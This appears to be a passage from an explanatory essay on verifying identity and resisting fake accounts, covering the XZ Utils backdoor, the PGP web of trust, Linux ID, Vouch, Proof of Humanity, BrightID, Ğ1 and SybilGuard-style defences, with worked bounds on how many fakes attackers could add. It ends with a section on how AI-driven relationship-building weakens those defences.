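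Some of the people Robin Sage approached checked her identity themselves, by calling the phone number on her profile, asking her to write from a military email account, or looking for her among the graduates of the university she claimed to have attended. Ryan said they had exposed her by the second day. But they had no central place to post a warning, and the doubts that some expressed in public did not stop others from connecting with her. As at the Debian party, a few people made a good check and almost nobody else benefited from it. Meanwhile, each person she approached could see the connections she had already made.

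### The maintainer of XZ Utils

The most serious of these cases began when Lasse Collin, an overworked volunteer programmer, got help maintaining XZ Utils, a free library for compressing files. Collin had done most of the maintenance for years. Nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used the library, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). People who ran Linux relied on distributions such as Debian and Fedora to choose sound software, and the distributions relied on Collin.

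In October 2021 somebody using the name "Jia Tan" began sending Collin small improvements. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), by the programmer Russ Cox, uses public emails and code to reconstruct what happened next. In April 2022 a "Jigar Kumar" complained on the project's mailing list that one of Tan's contributions was still pending. In May a "Dennis Ens" asked whether anybody still maintained the Java version. Collin apologised for being slow and said Tan might take on a bigger role.

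The two kept up the pressure through June. Kumar wrote that nothing would progress without a new maintainer. Collin answered that XZ was an unpaid hobby and that long-term mental health problems had limited the time spent on it. Ens expressed sympathy, then suggested handing part of the project to someone else. On 29 June Collin told the list that Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already", and by the end of the year Tan could change the project's code directly.

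Kumar and Ens would have looked to Collin like two users who had separately lost patience. The journalist Brian Krebs later noticed that many of the email addresses involved had never appeared anywhere else on the internet, even in leaked data. Cox thinks the attacker probably created them to push Collin into sharing control. This is an inference, and *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) found no direct links between the accounts. It is also hard to know how much the emails mattered. Collin had mentioned a bigger role for Tan before most of them arrived, and the complaint about slow progress was true.

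Tan earned trust mainly through work, which included reviewing other people's code competently, answering users' questions and preparing releases. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) reports more than 500 patches by Tan across several projects. Within XZ, Przymus and Durieux found that Tan contributed more documentation and translation than program code, and they suspect that software did much of the translating. Only eight of Tan's changes were found to be malicious.

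This record was good evidence that Tan was capable and reliable, since a careless programmer could not have produced it. But a patient attacker had every reason to produce the same record. In terms of Bayes' rule, years of good work had a high likelihood ratio for telling skilled contributors from poor ones, but a ratio close to 1 for telling loyal contributors from patient saboteurs. Przymus and Durieux expect language models to make such a record easier to build, and suggest crediting automated changes to the tool instead of the person who ran it.

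In February 2024 Tan released a version of XZ with a hidden backdoor. On certain Linux systems, the backdoor would have let anyone with a particular private key run commands on a server without logging in. In late March Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins were using an unusual amount of processing power and traced the cause to XZ. By then the backdoor had reached test versions of several Linux distributions. Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anyone used it.

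### A trusted name under new management

The distributions' confidence in XZ dated from the years when Collin ran it alone. According to Cox's timeline, Collin built his final release in January 2023 and Tan built the next one in March. The project's name, purpose and most of its code stayed the same, so anyone who judged it by its past would have had little reason to check again. Debian added the first backdoored version to its development branch two days after Tan released it. There is no record of when the distributions last considered who controlled XZ, but a judgement made in 2020 would have been correct at the time and wrong by 2023.

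The code that reviewers could easily inspect also differed from the package that the distributions used. Tan hid the harmful program among test files in the public code, where unreadable files were normal, but included the script that activated it only in the release package. A reviewer who read every script in the public code could honestly report that none of them installed a backdoor, but that report would not apply to the package. After the discovery, Arch Linux and Haiku, two other operating systems, switched to building XZ from the public code.

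### Would an identity check have stopped Jia Tan?

*On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) describes Tan's name as presumably a pseudonym. If Collin had required a passport and a live video call, the attacker would have had to forge a document, steal one or find a person willing to appear. That would have made the attack harder and might have given investigators someone to look for, which could have deterred some attackers. But whoever was behind Tan had already spent more than two years on the project, and could probably have found a real person with real papers. Even with a correct legal name, Collin would not have known what that person intended to do.

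A credential limited to one per person would have been more useful against the supporting accounts. If a single person was writing as Tan, Kumar and Ens, a mailing list that allowed each person one account would have admitted only one of them. Three colleagues in the same office would still have been admitted, though their opinions would have been no more independent than those of one person using three names.

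Identity checks would also have had drawbacks. Many people who help volunteer projects prefer not to give their names, and Collin, who was already short of time, would have had to inspect documents or find an issuer to rely on. Przymus and Durieux still list stricter background checks for new maintainers among the practices that have emerged since the attack, and Linux ID, an identity scheme for Linux developers, is partly a response to it.

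Other measures restrict what a trusted person can do alone. The Intercept (2024) pointed out that Tan, as a co-maintainer, could add code without anyone's approval. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* proposes having several people review each change, running automated tests of the software in isolation, and recording every signature on a release in a public log. These rules would have applied to Tan regardless of who Tan really was. They might still have failed, because reviewers seldom study test files closely, and because an attacker who could invent two impatient users could also try to supply the second reviewer. A rule requiring two approvals therefore depends on evidence that they come from two people who are independent of each other.

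### What to ask at each link

At every link, a relying party should ask what was checked, by whom, when, and against which adversary. People most easily forget the adversary. Collin had watched Tan's work closely and recently, which was a sound check against incompetence and a weak one against a saboteur. For Ruth's badge, the forum might get these answers:

| Link | What was checked | By whom | When | Against which adversary |
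|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passport | Birth record, photograph, earlier passports | Passport office staff | Up to ten years ago | People seeking a false or second identity |
| Bank's statement | Passport, and a face on camera | A contractor's software | When Ruth opened the account | Fraudsters and money launderers |
| Wallet credential | Login to the bank account | The bank's login system | When Ruth set up the app | Password thieves |
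| Badge | Validity of the credential, signature from the phone | The forum's software | When Ruth last signed in | People with forged or copied credentials |

The forum should worry more about the bank's answer than about the age of the passport. A bank looks for customers who are hiding the source of their money, and it has no particular reason to look for someone who opens an ordinary account to get a badge. Nobody in the table checks for a genuine customer who lets a program post for them. If the forum fears this abuse most, a stricter passport check won't help, and it will have to watch what its members do after they join.

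## How do communities admit members by personal vouching?

Debian's developers were building PGP's web of trust when they checked one another's passports. Decisions in that web come from counting personal vouches. Later communities have kept the idea but changed who may vouch, what people promise when they vouch, and what happens to those who vouch badly.

### How PGP counts signatures

To vouch for Ruth's PGP key, a friend checks that its fingerprint, a 40-character code computed from the key, matches the one Ruth reads out, and that she is the person named on the key. The friend then signs the key and the name together, and either of them can publish the signature. Only one part of the friend's own PGP key can make this kind of signature. Ryabitsev's *Kernel Maintainer PGP guide* calls that part the Certify key and advises developers to keep it offline except for jobs such as signing other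 people's keys after a conference.

*How does trust work?* (Bruestle, 2000) distinguishes the two ratings that GnuPG, a free program that implements PGP, gives every key. *Validity* is whether the key belongs to the person named on it. *Trust* is whether the user relies on that person to check other people's keys. The user sets trust by hand and keeps it private, while the program works out validity from the signatures on the key. By default, it accepts a key as valid if the user has signed it, if one fully trusted person has signed it, or if three marginally trusted people have. The signers' own keys must also be valid, and the chain back to the user's key can have at most five links.

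GnuPG's developers test these rules on a small imaginary group, in a script that the operating system DragonFly BSD includes with its copy of the program. Alice has signed Bobby's key, Bobby has signed the keys of Carol, David and Frank, and those three have signed Grace's. The signatures stay the same throughout, and only Alice's settings change:

| Alice's settings | Keys of Carol, David and Frank | Grace's key |
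|---|---|---|
| She trusts Bobby fully | Valid | Unknown |
| She also trusts Carol and David marginally | Valid | Marginal, one signature short |
| She also trusts Frank marginally | Valid | Valid |
| The same, but with chains limited to two links | Valid | Out of reach |

In the second row, the program accepts Carol's key, which has one signature, but not Grace's, which has three. Signatures from people Alice has never rated would not help Grace, however many she had. Another user who rated the signers differently could get the opposite result from the same signatures.

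The three-signature rule protects Alice if Carol makes a careless mistake, but not if Bobby is dishonest. Alice knows the three signers' keys only through Bobby, who could have created all three and put the signers' names on them. He wouldn't need to, because Alice trusts him fully and would accept Grace's key on his signature alone.

Ryabitsev writes that very few people understand how the web of trust works. Even Krafft, who had tested Debian's developers with the Transnational Republic card, once asked on a mailing list whether the signature thresholds limited how far the program searches. Lebbing (2017), in *Managing the WoT with GPG*, pointed out that a separate setting does that. Ryabitsev recommends combining the web of trust with "trust on first use", in which GnuPG accepts the first key it receives for a person and warns the user if a different one appears later. This can expose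 an impostor whose key arrives second, but nobody has vouched for the first key.

### The Linux kernel's keyring

Linux kernel developers use PGP to protect their code from tampering. After an intruder broke into kernel.org's servers in 2011, its administrators decided to assume that any server might be compromised and to rely on developers' signatures instead.

A developer who wants to join the Linux kernel's web of trust needs two existing members to sign their key, according to LF Decentralized Trust's *Decentralized Trust Infrastructure at LF*. The signers normally meet the newcomer in person and look at an identity document. The new key must also be within five signatures of the key of Linux's creator, Linus Torvalds. A 2025 count found 602 valid keys. Ryabitsev keeps them in a shared repository so that developers don't each have to collect the keys and signatures themselves.

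The keyring probably stays small because people must meet in person to sign keys and few have any use for a kernel key, not because of the five-signature limit. If everyone on the keyring signed ten new keys, more than 100,000 keys would be within five signatures of Torvalds.

A signature on the keyring means only that a key belongs to a named person. Other developers have to review that person's work to judge whether they write good code and have honest intentions.

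### Linux ID

LF Decentralized Trust, a branch of the Linux Foundation, has two complaints about this system. It works only if the signatures are public, which reveals who knows whom, and it needs too much manual work to suit thousands of other projects. Linux ID is a proposed replacement with two main kinds of credential:

- A *relationship credential* records a tie between two people. When Ruth meets a maintainer, their apps exchange private identifiers and each signs a credential that contains the pair.
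- A *membership credential* comes from the community and states that Ruth belongs to it. She could show it to another project that has never heard of her.

In *The Linux Kernel Trusts Your Code. Should It Trust You?*, Affinidi, the company building much of the software, adds an earlier step in which an employer, a government or the Linux Foundation confirms that Ruth is a real person. Maintainers then vouch for her. Their vouches expire after a set time, and they can withdraw them sooner. Ruth keeps the same identifier when she changes her key, so she doesn't have to collect her vouches again.

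Like PGP signatures, relationship credentials can't show that Ruth has joined only once. LF Decentralized Trust therefore counts a membership credential as a personhood credential only if the community issues just one to each person. A private network would also make it harder to find groups of keys that mostly sign one another, which anyone can search for in the present keyring. The design allows an AI agent to issue and accept credentials for its owner, which is an odd choice if a credential is supposed to show that two people know each other.

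Two hundred people tried the technology at a one-day conference in February 2026. LF Decentralized Trust counted more than 650 connections between people and more than 250 between people and software agents. Affinidi counted 251 connections between peers and 148 exchanged relationship credentials. Both sets of figures show that the app worked, but neither shows whether people checked who they were connecting with.

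Affinidi's chief executive, Glenn Gore, said the system "doesn't completely erase" attacks like the one on XZ but "just raises the cost". Lasse Collin would presumably have vouched for Jia Tan after Tan's two years of useful work, so most of the added difficulty for the attacker would have come from the issuer's identity check.

In October 2026 the proposal reached the Linux Plumbers Conference in Prague. In their session abstract, *Cryptographic Proofs of Personhood*, Reed, Gore and Montgomery (2026) promised to demonstrate that kernel.org could adopt the system. LF Decentralized Trust also wanted a version ready for the kernel's maintainers to review the next day. There seems to be no public account of what the maintainers thought, and no announcement that kernel.org will switch. Affinidi's description from that spring, "still being explored", is probably still accurate.

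Some developers doubt that the idea is new. When kernellogger posted the plan on the kernel's social network, one reader asked whether it was just the thirty-year-old PGP web of trust. The personal vouches are much the same, and the main differences are in privacy, automation and an added check by an issuer.

### Vouch

The programmer Mitchell Hashimoto released Vouch in February 2026 because strangers were using AI tools to produce plausible but poor code and sending it to volunteer projects, whose maintainers had to spend time reviewing it. Under Vouch, people no one has vouched for can't contribute, and a project can "denounce" very bad users, which blocks them (Willison, *Vouch*, 2026).

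The system relies on a text file with one username per line, where a minus sign in front of a name marks a denounced user. When somebody proposes a change to the code, a script looks up their username and can close the proposal automatically if nobody has vouched for them. According to It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem*, only people with permission to change the project's code could vouch at launch, so newcomers could not bring in their friends. An update from Hashimoto (username mitchellh) later let projects keep a separate list of people who may vouch.

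Maintainers who use Vouch attest to a contributor's conduct much more than to their humanness. In Hashimoto's projects, they vouch for people who introduce themselves and describe how they would like to contribute. The maintainers don't ask for a document or a meeting, and a language model could write the introduction. According to the project's description, *Vouch* by mitchellh, the script lets bots through automatically. A maintainer who vouches for Ruth's account is predicting that her proposals will be worth reading.

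*Open Source Stewardship Communities* (Robles and German, 2026) describes the same motive in other projects that restrict outside code. The maintainers of these projects often use AI agents heavily themselves. Having an agent write a change now takes them less effort than reviewing a stranger's, so they reject outside code even if a person wrote every line.

A project can also import the lists of other projects. Suppose a small project imports these three lines from a larger neighbour:

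| Line in the neighbour's file | What its maintainers knew | What the small project inherits |
|---|---|---|
| `ruth` | She introduced herself last week | Ruth may propose changes |
| `omar` | He had contributed good work for five years | Omar may propose changes |
| `-dana argued in review` | She had one quarrel with one maintainer | Dana is blocked |

The small project gets its neighbour's decisions without most of the reasons for them. Each line of the list has room for a comment, but no fixed place for a date, the voucher's name or the evidence, so Ruth and Omar look equally trustworthy. If the project imports five lists, its standard is only as strict as that of the loosest list, just as the forum's was only as strict as that of its weakest issuer. Dana may also be blocked by maintainers she has never met.

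A bad import does limited damage because a vouch only lets someone propose a change, and reviewers still decide whether to accept it. Importing a list of people who can change code directly would be far more dangerous.

Soon after the launch, rosslazer announced in *Show HN* an index that collected Vouch files from across GitHub, the site that hosts most such projects. The index scored each user, giving more weight to vouches from popular projects, and rosslazer planned to use the scores to approve contributors automatically. A commenter objected that anyone could set up several projects, vouch for themselves in each and buy popularity ratings to raise their score. Rosslazer liked the better formula the commenter suggested, but said so few projects used Vouch that the most basic method would do.

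There is little evidence of how well Vouch works. More than 3,000 GitHub users had bookmarked the project by mid-February, according to Ecosyste.ms, but people can bookmark a project without using it. Robles and German examined the AI policies of 209 projects and give five examples of maintainers who use AI agents while restricting outside code. Of these, only Ghostty, Hashimoto's own terminal program, uses this kind of vouching, and it was still doing so in September. Nobody seems to have published figures on how many bad proposals the system stopped or how many good contributors gave up.

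### Proof of Humanity

Proof of Humanity, a registry on the Ethereum blockchain, tries to establish what PGP leaves out, namely that each member has joined only once. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* described the design in 2020, before the registry opened. An application goes through four steps:

1. The applicant submits a photograph, a short biography and a video, along with a deposit.
2. An existing member vouches for the applicant and puts money at stake.
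3. Anyone who thinks that the applicant is fake or already registered can challenge the entry.
4. Jurors in Kleros, an online court, decide the case. If they find that the entry is false or a duplicate, the voucher loses both the money and their own place in the registry, and the money rewards the person who exposed the entry.

The voucher does not need to know whether the applicant has registered before, because anyone can compare the videos. But members have to show their faces publicly, which *Who Watches the Watchmen?* predicted would discourage many people. Its reviewers also doubted that the penalties would prevent dishonest vouching, even though two of them had contributed informally to the project.

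Whether a penalty works depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose a voucher stakes $100, values membership at $50, and has a 20% chance of being exposed and losing both. The expected cost of a false vouch is then 0.2 × $150, or $30, so a $40 bribe is worth taking. Doubling the stake raises the expected cost to $50 but shuts out people who can't spare $200. Keeping the stake at $100 and raising the chance of exposure to 50% makes the expected cost $75. An honest member fooled by a fake applicant loses as much as a member who took a bribe, so careful people have good reason to vouch only for close friends.

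An attacker can also attack the registry's rules instead of getting fake members admitted under them. This happened to Humanity DAO, a separate Ethereum registry whose members voted on applicants' social media profiles. It reached about 640 members in 2019. Its founder told the reviewers that one of several attacks changed the program to make applying prohibitively expensive. The creators had deliberately given themselves almost no power to alter the program after launch, and the project closed in January 2020. Proof of Humanity's members can vote to replace the Kleros court, which lets them remove a court that works badly but could also let a large enough group of fake members choose its own judges.

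### BrightID

BrightID members connect with people they know or have just met, and software analyses the resulting network to estimate who is likely to have several accounts. The analysis starts from a few accounts, called seeds, that the operators already trust. It then uses the ties between groups to score everyone else, on the assumption that fake accounts will have few ties to the trusted part of the network. BrightID does not require vouchers to put up money or applicants to publish a video.

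Each website or app can choose its own seeds and rules, so Ruth might count as a unique person in one app but not in another, even though her connections are the same. This gives apps more control, but Ruth may not be able to tell why one of them rejected her.

A patient attacker could beat the analysis by making real friends in several separate groups, under a different name in each. Every friend would honestly report knowing a real person. The fake identities would look like well-connected members, because people in one group don't know people in the others. The number of identities an attacker could add this way depends on the shape of the network.

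In 2020 BrightID had 556 users with a positive score, and nobody had yet shown that the analysis could withstand several kinds of attack at once. The charity Hedge for Humanity planned to pay each user a dollar a month, partly to tempt attackers into revealing the system's weaknesses. This was a sensible test for a small network, but so small a payment would not attract attackers willing to put in much effort, so passing it would have shown little about how BrightID would cope with larger rewards.

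### What a voucher risks, and who can't find one

The same word covers very different promises in these systems:

| System | What the voucher asserts | What a false vouch costs the voucher | Who has trouble joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGP and the kernel's keyring | This key belongs to this named person | No fixed penalty, though others may stop trusting the voucher | People who can't travel to meet members |
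| Linux ID, as proposed | I have a relationship with this person | No fixed penalty announced | People without a recognised issuer or a maintainer who knows them |
| Vouch | This account will probably contribute usefully | Some wasted reviewing time | People whose introductions maintainers ignore or dislike |
| Proof of Humanity | This is a real person who may join | The stake and the voucher's own membership | People without a member to ask, money for a deposit or the wish to show their face |
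| BrightID | I know or have met this person | No deposit, but perhaps a lower score | Groups with no ties to the seeds |

A PGP user who stops trusting a careless signer doesn't have to tell anyone, because trust ratings are private. The signer may never learn of the mistake, and other users may keep relying on that signer.

The table's last column may matter most to an honest newcomer. Contacts shape who joins Duniter, a digital currency whose members vouch for one another. Applicants need vouches from five members and must be within five connections of a well-connected "referent" member. Members promise to vouch only for people they have met or know well enough to reach in several ways. These rules slow the creation of fake accounts, but they also slow honest applicants. By September 2020, seven years after the project began, the currency had 2,801 holders, and its web of trust was growing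 mainly in France and nearby countries.

Robles and German worry about the same effect in software projects. People tend to form ties with others like themselves, so maintainers may choose newcomers who resemble them. Future maintainers come from those newcomers, so the effect could build. Until recently, strangers could prove themselves by sending in good code, but under Vouch they need a maintainer's approval before anyone will look at it. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) suggests that contributors could carry evidence of their reputation or personhood between projects, but warns that this might turn open source into a closed system.

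Communities can help newcomers who have no friends inside by arranging introductions. BrightID held weekly online meetings where applicants could meet members, and kernel developers sign keys at conferences they would attend anyway. But a member who has talked to a newcomer for ten minutes can say much less about her than someone who has known her for ten years, and PGP doesn't require signers to record how long they have known the person.

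## How many fake members can a few dishonest ones add?

A dishonest member can vouch for a person who doesn't exist. If a community admits anyone with a certain number of vouches, that many dishonest members can add unlimited fakes, as Douceur showed. Communities therefore need another rule. Ğ1, the first currency built on Duniter, limits how many vouches each member can give and requires everyone to be close to the best-connected members in the network of vouches. Other systems limit how many fakes an attacker can add for each honest person they fool.

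### The rules of Ğ1

Ğ1 pays every member a kind of basic income in newly created money, so a person with ten accounts would collect ten incomes. Its members call their vouches certifications. Isenmann (2025), in *Analysis of the Sybil defense of Duniter-based cryptocurrencies*, reduces a protocol of about a hundred rules to three that shape the network:

- Every member must have received at least 5 certifications.
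- No member may give more than 100.
- Every member must be within 5 steps of at least 80% of the "referent" members.

A referent is a member who has both given and received enough certifications. The threshold is the fifth root of the number of members, which meant five of each when Ğ1 had 2,590 members in April 2020. Steps run outwards from the referent, so if a referent certified Omar and Omar certified Ruth, Ruth is two steps away. When five members want to admit a newcomer, at least one of the five must be within four steps of each referent, for 80% of the referents, so that the newcomer is within five.

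### The worst case, by hand

Suppose five dishonest members have never certified anybody, so they have 500 unused certifications. Each fake needs five, but they can add more than 100 fakes because every fake has 100 certifications of its own and can help admit the next one. Once a few fakes exist, each new one needs only one certification from one of the five dishonest members and can get the other four from earlier fakes.

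If each fake uses one certification from an attacker, 500 certifications admit at most 500 fakes one step from the attackers. The true number is 490, because the first fake needs certifications from all five attackers, the second needs them from four, and so on until there are enough fakes to supply the other four certifications. Isenmann's upper bound leaves out the extra certifications used on the first few fakes.

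Each of the 500 fakes had 100 certifications and spent four, on average, on the others. That leaves 96 each, or 48,000 in total, and each of these can admit one fake two steps from the attackers. The total is now 48,500. Every further layer can be 96 times as large as the last, which gives Isenmann's general formula:

fakes within *k* steps ≤ *c(A)* × ((*D* − *d* + 1)^*k* − 1) / (*D* − *d*)

Here *c(A)* is the attackers' stock of unused certifications, *D* is the most a member can give (100), and *d* is the fewest a member must receive (5). With *c(A)* = 500, the bound grows as follows:

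| Steps from the attackers | New fakes | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 |
| 2 | 48,000 | 48,500 |
| 3 | 4,608,000 | 4,656,500 |
| 4 | 442,368,000 | 447,024,500 |
| 5 | 42,467,328,000 | 42,914,352,500 |

The last total, about 4.3 × 10¹⁰, is roughly five times the world's population. Isenmann gives the worst case as about 2 × 10¹⁰ without stating *c(A)*. That total corresponds to about 240 unused certifications, the number five attackers would have left after giving away half of their certifications.

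Both totals assume that every referent has certified the attackers directly. Even then, five layers may be one too many, because a fake in the fifth layer would be six steps from the referents. Four layers would still allow 447 million fakes.

### What the distance rule does

Without the distance rule, attackers could keep adding layers of fakes forever. The rule limits them because each layer is one step further from the honest referents than the last. If the attackers are three steps from most referents, only two layers of fakes fit within the limit of five. If they are five steps away, they can't admit anybody. The attackers' position in the network therefore matters far more than how many certifications they have left.

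Isenmann drew 100,000 random groups of five members from the real network of April 2020 and calculated how many fakes each group could add with a simple strategy. All five attackers certify every fake until they run out of certifications. Each group of five fakes then does the same, and so on until the distance rule stops them. A typical group could add about 100 fakes, and a few groups could add about 1,500. With this strategy, the five attackers can add at most 100 fakes themselves, so in a typical attack the distance rule seems to have stopped those fakes from adding more.

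These results are far below 20 billion, but they aren't upper limits. Isenmann calls the simulated strategy inefficient, and attackers who let their fakes certify one another could get up to 490 into the first layer instead of 100. Isenmann concludes that the three rules can prevent large attacks in a network of this size, but the simulation supports only the weaker claim that one simple attack usually stays small. Even 100 fakes would be about 4% of the membership, and if 26 groups of five could each add that many without interfering with one another, those 130 dishonest people could double the network.

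The rule applies the same way to five attackers as to five honest friends, so a village with few ties to the rest of the network may be unable to admit its own residents.

The model also leaves out several features of the real system. A member can make a new certification only every five days, so making 100 takes about 500 days, which gives other members time to notice. Certifications and members can disappear. When someone no longer meets the distance rule, Ğ1 removes them, then removes anyone who fails the rule as a result, until everyone left complies. Isenmann suspects that this helps attackers. If they created enough fake referents, honest members would no longer be within the required distance of 80% of all referents, and the system would remove the honest members.

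### Advogato and the flow of trust

In Ğ1, the number of new fakes an attacker can add is proportional to the number they already have. Advogato, a website for free software developers, tried to prevent this by letting only a fixed amount of trust through each honest member. Its founder explains in *Attack Resistant Trust Metrics* (Levien, 2004) why a site can't safely judge each applicant separately. If three certifications are enough to admit Ruth, an attacker who controls her three certifiers can give the same three certifications to any number of fakes. The site would have to admit them all, because their evidence is identical to Ruth's.

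Advogato, launched in 1999, evaluates all accounts together. Its operators start from a trusted seed, as BrightID's do. A program then sends a limited quantity of trust outwards from the seed along the certifications. Each account's capacity depends on its distance from the seed: 800 units for the seed itself, 200 at one or two steps, 50 at three steps, and less beyond that. An accepted account keeps one unit and can pass on the rest. The program finds the maximum flow, the arrangement that delivers a unit to as many accounts as possible, and accepts the accounts that receive one.

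Suppose Ruth is three steps from the seed and an attacker tricks her into certifying a fake. She can pass on at most 49 units, so at most 49 fakes can get in through her, however many the attacker creates. If the attacker fools several members, the limit is the sum of what each can pass on.

In *A comparison of two trust metrics*, Ruderman (2004) found two weaknesses. One is that the damage depends heavily on who is fooled, and there is little reason to think a member four steps from the seed is four times harder to trick than one five steps away.

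The other is a gap in the security proof, which uses members' capacities *after* the attack, even though an attacker can raise them. In Ruderman's example, the attacker fools one well-placed member with a capacity of 400 and 400 distant members with a capacity of 1 each. If fooling a member takes effort equal to their capacity, the total effort is 800, and the limit appears to be 399 fakes. But the well-placed member certifies one of the attacker's accounts, and that account certifies the 400 distant members. This puts them two steps from the well-placed member, so each one's capacity rises to 25. Each can then pass on 24 units, and the limit becomes 400 × 24 + 399, or 9,999 fakes.

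Ruderman announced the flaw in a Squarefree post, *The Advogato trust metric is not attack-resistant*. In the comments, Matt Brubeck objected that an attacker might be able to make people certify fakes but not one another. Ruderman answered that the attacker could use a fake as the go-between, which would at most quadruple the effort required, and Brubeck agreed.

Levien reports that the site had more than 1,000 active accounts and an extremely low level of spam and trolling, and calls this strong anecdotal evidence for the method. But it is hard to know how many people seriously tried to attack a message board for programmers. Its users were also easy to fool. Somebody registered as "rms", the initials of the free software leader Richard Stallman, and 288 users certified the account at the highest level. One of them was fairly sure that the account was fake but thought the real Stallman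 deserved the credit. A limit on fake accounts per fooled member protects little if a famous name can fool that many members. *Attack-Resistant Trust Metrics*, a later book chapter on the site, concludes that the method met its goals but works well only if people use it as its mathematics assumes.

### Random walks among friends

*SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2008) describes a system that applies a similar idea without a central operator. The system works on a network of people who know and trust one another, such as colleagues and relatives. An attacker can create a million accounts and connect them to each other in any pattern, but must persuade an honest person to accept each connection between that person and a fake account, called an attack edge. The fakes therefore form a large group with only a few connections to the honest members.

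SybilGuard finds such groups with random walks. A walk starts at one member, moves to one of that member's friends, then to one of that friend's friends, and so on. In a well-connected network, a walk could soon reach almost any honest member, but it will seldom cross one of the few attack edges. For a walk from a random honest member, the chance of crossing is at most the number of attack edges times the length of the walk, divided by the number of honest members. With 1,000 attack edges, 10 steps and a million honest members, the chance is at most 1%.

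When Ruth's software has to decide whether to accept Omar, it checks whether walks from the two of them meet:

1. If both are honest, their walks stay among honest members and, if they are long enough, will very probably meet.
2. If Omar is a fake, his walk can reach Ruth's only across an attack edge.
3. Every member forwards walks by a fixed table, so a walk that arrives from one friend always leaves towards the same other friend. All walks that enter across one attack edge therefore follow the same path and differ only in how many steps they have left.
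4. Honest members on that path register one account for each possible walk. If walks have 2,000 steps, no more than about 2,000 fakes can register through one attack edge.

At two thousand fakes per attack edge, an attacker with 500 attack edges could add enough fakes to outnumber the honest members in a network of a million people. In *SybilLimit*, Yu, Gibbons and colleagues replaced the long walks with many short ones and compared only the last tie that each walk crosses. In their experiments, this reduced the number of fakes per attack edge to about 10, so an attacker would need nearly 100,000 attack edges to do the same. They also proved that no method of this type can get far below one fake per attack edge, because so few fakes hardly change the shape of the network.

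SybilRank is meant for a company that can see its whole network. According to *A Survey on Privacy and Security in Online Social Networks* (2015), it starts from users known to be honest and calculates how likely short random walks from them are to end at each user. It then divides this score by the user's number of friends, so that popular users gain no advantage, and ranks everyone. Most fakes should come near the bottom, since a short walk is unlikely to reach them. *The Art of Social Bots* (2019) reports that SybilGuard and SybilLimit don't scale to large social networks and are highly vulnerable if an attacker takes over members with many friends. SybilGuard's designers had suggested that each member have at most, say, 30 friends, so that one stolen account would not create hundreds of attack edges.

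### Are honest people one group?

These methods assume that the honest part of the network is fast mixing, meaning that after a small number of steps, a random walk's position no longer depends on where it started. The number of steps needed grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of members, so a network a thousand times larger needs only a few more. If honest people form several groups with few ties between them, a walk tends to stay in the group where it began, and people in the other groups look like fakes.

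The SybilLimit team tested three real networks of up to nearly a million members and found that 10 to 20 steps were enough. Later measurements were less favourable. A survey of many datasets, described in *Systems Applications of Social Networks* (2017), found that some networks mixed much more slowly than others, and that walks from some members needed more steps than walks from others in the same network. Longer walks are a poor solution because they are more likely to cross an attack edge.

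*An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses* (Viswanath, Post and colleagues, 2010) compared SybilGuard, SybilLimit and two related methods. It found that all four in effect rank people by how well connected they are to the member doing the judging, with everyone in that member's own community first. An ordinary program for finding communities, not designed to catch fakes, did about as well.

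They then tested what happens when honest people form more than one community. They built a network of 512 honest members and rewired it in stages until it had two halves with only five links between them. At each stage, they added 256 fakes, connected to random honest members by 40 links in total. As the halves lost links to each other, all four methods got worse at telling fakes from honest members, until they did little better than guessing. This makes sense because by the end each half had about 20 links to the fakes and only five to the other honest half. Across eight real networks, the methods also did worse the more sharply the network was divided into communities.

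Attackers can also choose whom to befriend. When Viswanath and colleagues placed the fakes' links close to the member doing the judging in a Facebook network of 514 graduate students, the methods did worse than guessing, ranking the fakes above most honest students.

Yu answered these criticisms in a 2011 survey, *Sybil Defenses via Social Networks*. Slow mixing weakens SybilLimit's guarantee only gradually. Members with very few friends cause much of the slowness, and the system could require newcomers to have at least five friends before they can vote or otherwise contribute. Until then, they could still borrow a friend's judgements about others. This is a reasonable repair for the mathematics, but in some datasets, removing everyone with fewer than five friends removes over half the network.

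Yu replies that targeted attacks mislead only the members they target. An attacker can surround Ruth with fakes but can't surround everybody, so most members will still judge correctly. This reasoning holds for SybilLimit, where each member judges separately, but Yu says targeted attacks would succeed if everyone adopted the judgements of a few trusted members. Advogato, with its fixed seed, has this weakness, and BrightID and SybilRank might too, depending on how many seeds they use and how well the operators hide them. Viswanath and colleagues suggest choosing known members in every community, which would help with divided networks and give an attacker more people to surround.

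*SoK*, a 2013 survey by Alvisi, Clement and colleagues, explains these defences through the theory of random walks and identifies a way of finding communities that has a provable guarantee. It also reports a simulated attack on a real network, in which the defences did badly because each fake made its own honest friends instead of relying on a few shared attack edges. This result is consistent with the guarantees, since a limit of 10 fakes per attack edge excludes none of the fakes when there are more attack edges than fakes.

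### When friendships are cheap

All of these limits depend on how many honest people an attacker can win over, and the designers assumed that winning people over takes time. Isenmann makes this assumption explicit in arguing that the worst case for Ğ1 is impossible. That case requires every referent to certify the attackers, but the anthropologist Robin Dunbar estimated that one person can maintain only about 150 stable relationships. With 150 each, it would take four people to maintain the 500 friendships needed to overwhelm SybilGuard and nearly 700 to maintain the 100,000 needed against SybilLimit.

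An AI system that can keep up thousands of conversations removes this limit for the attacker. The people it befriends still have limited time, and caps on friends or certifications make fakes compete with real acquaintances for a place. But 100,000 attack edges in a network of a million people is only one for every ten members, so the attack would succeed even if most people refused every approach.

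When friendships are easy to make, the attack that Alvisi and colleagues simulated also becomes more attractive, because an operator can give every fake its own circle of friends. Even the simple bots that Boshmaf and colleagues ran on Facebook in 2011 averaged about 28 friends each. Those were weak ties, which SybilGuard would not have counted. Yu proposed finding the strong ties in such a network by looking for pairs of people who had video calls, chatted regularly or discussed personal matters. A language model can now chat regularly and discuss personal matters at very little cost, and synthetic video makes video calls less convincing as evidence of a strong tie.

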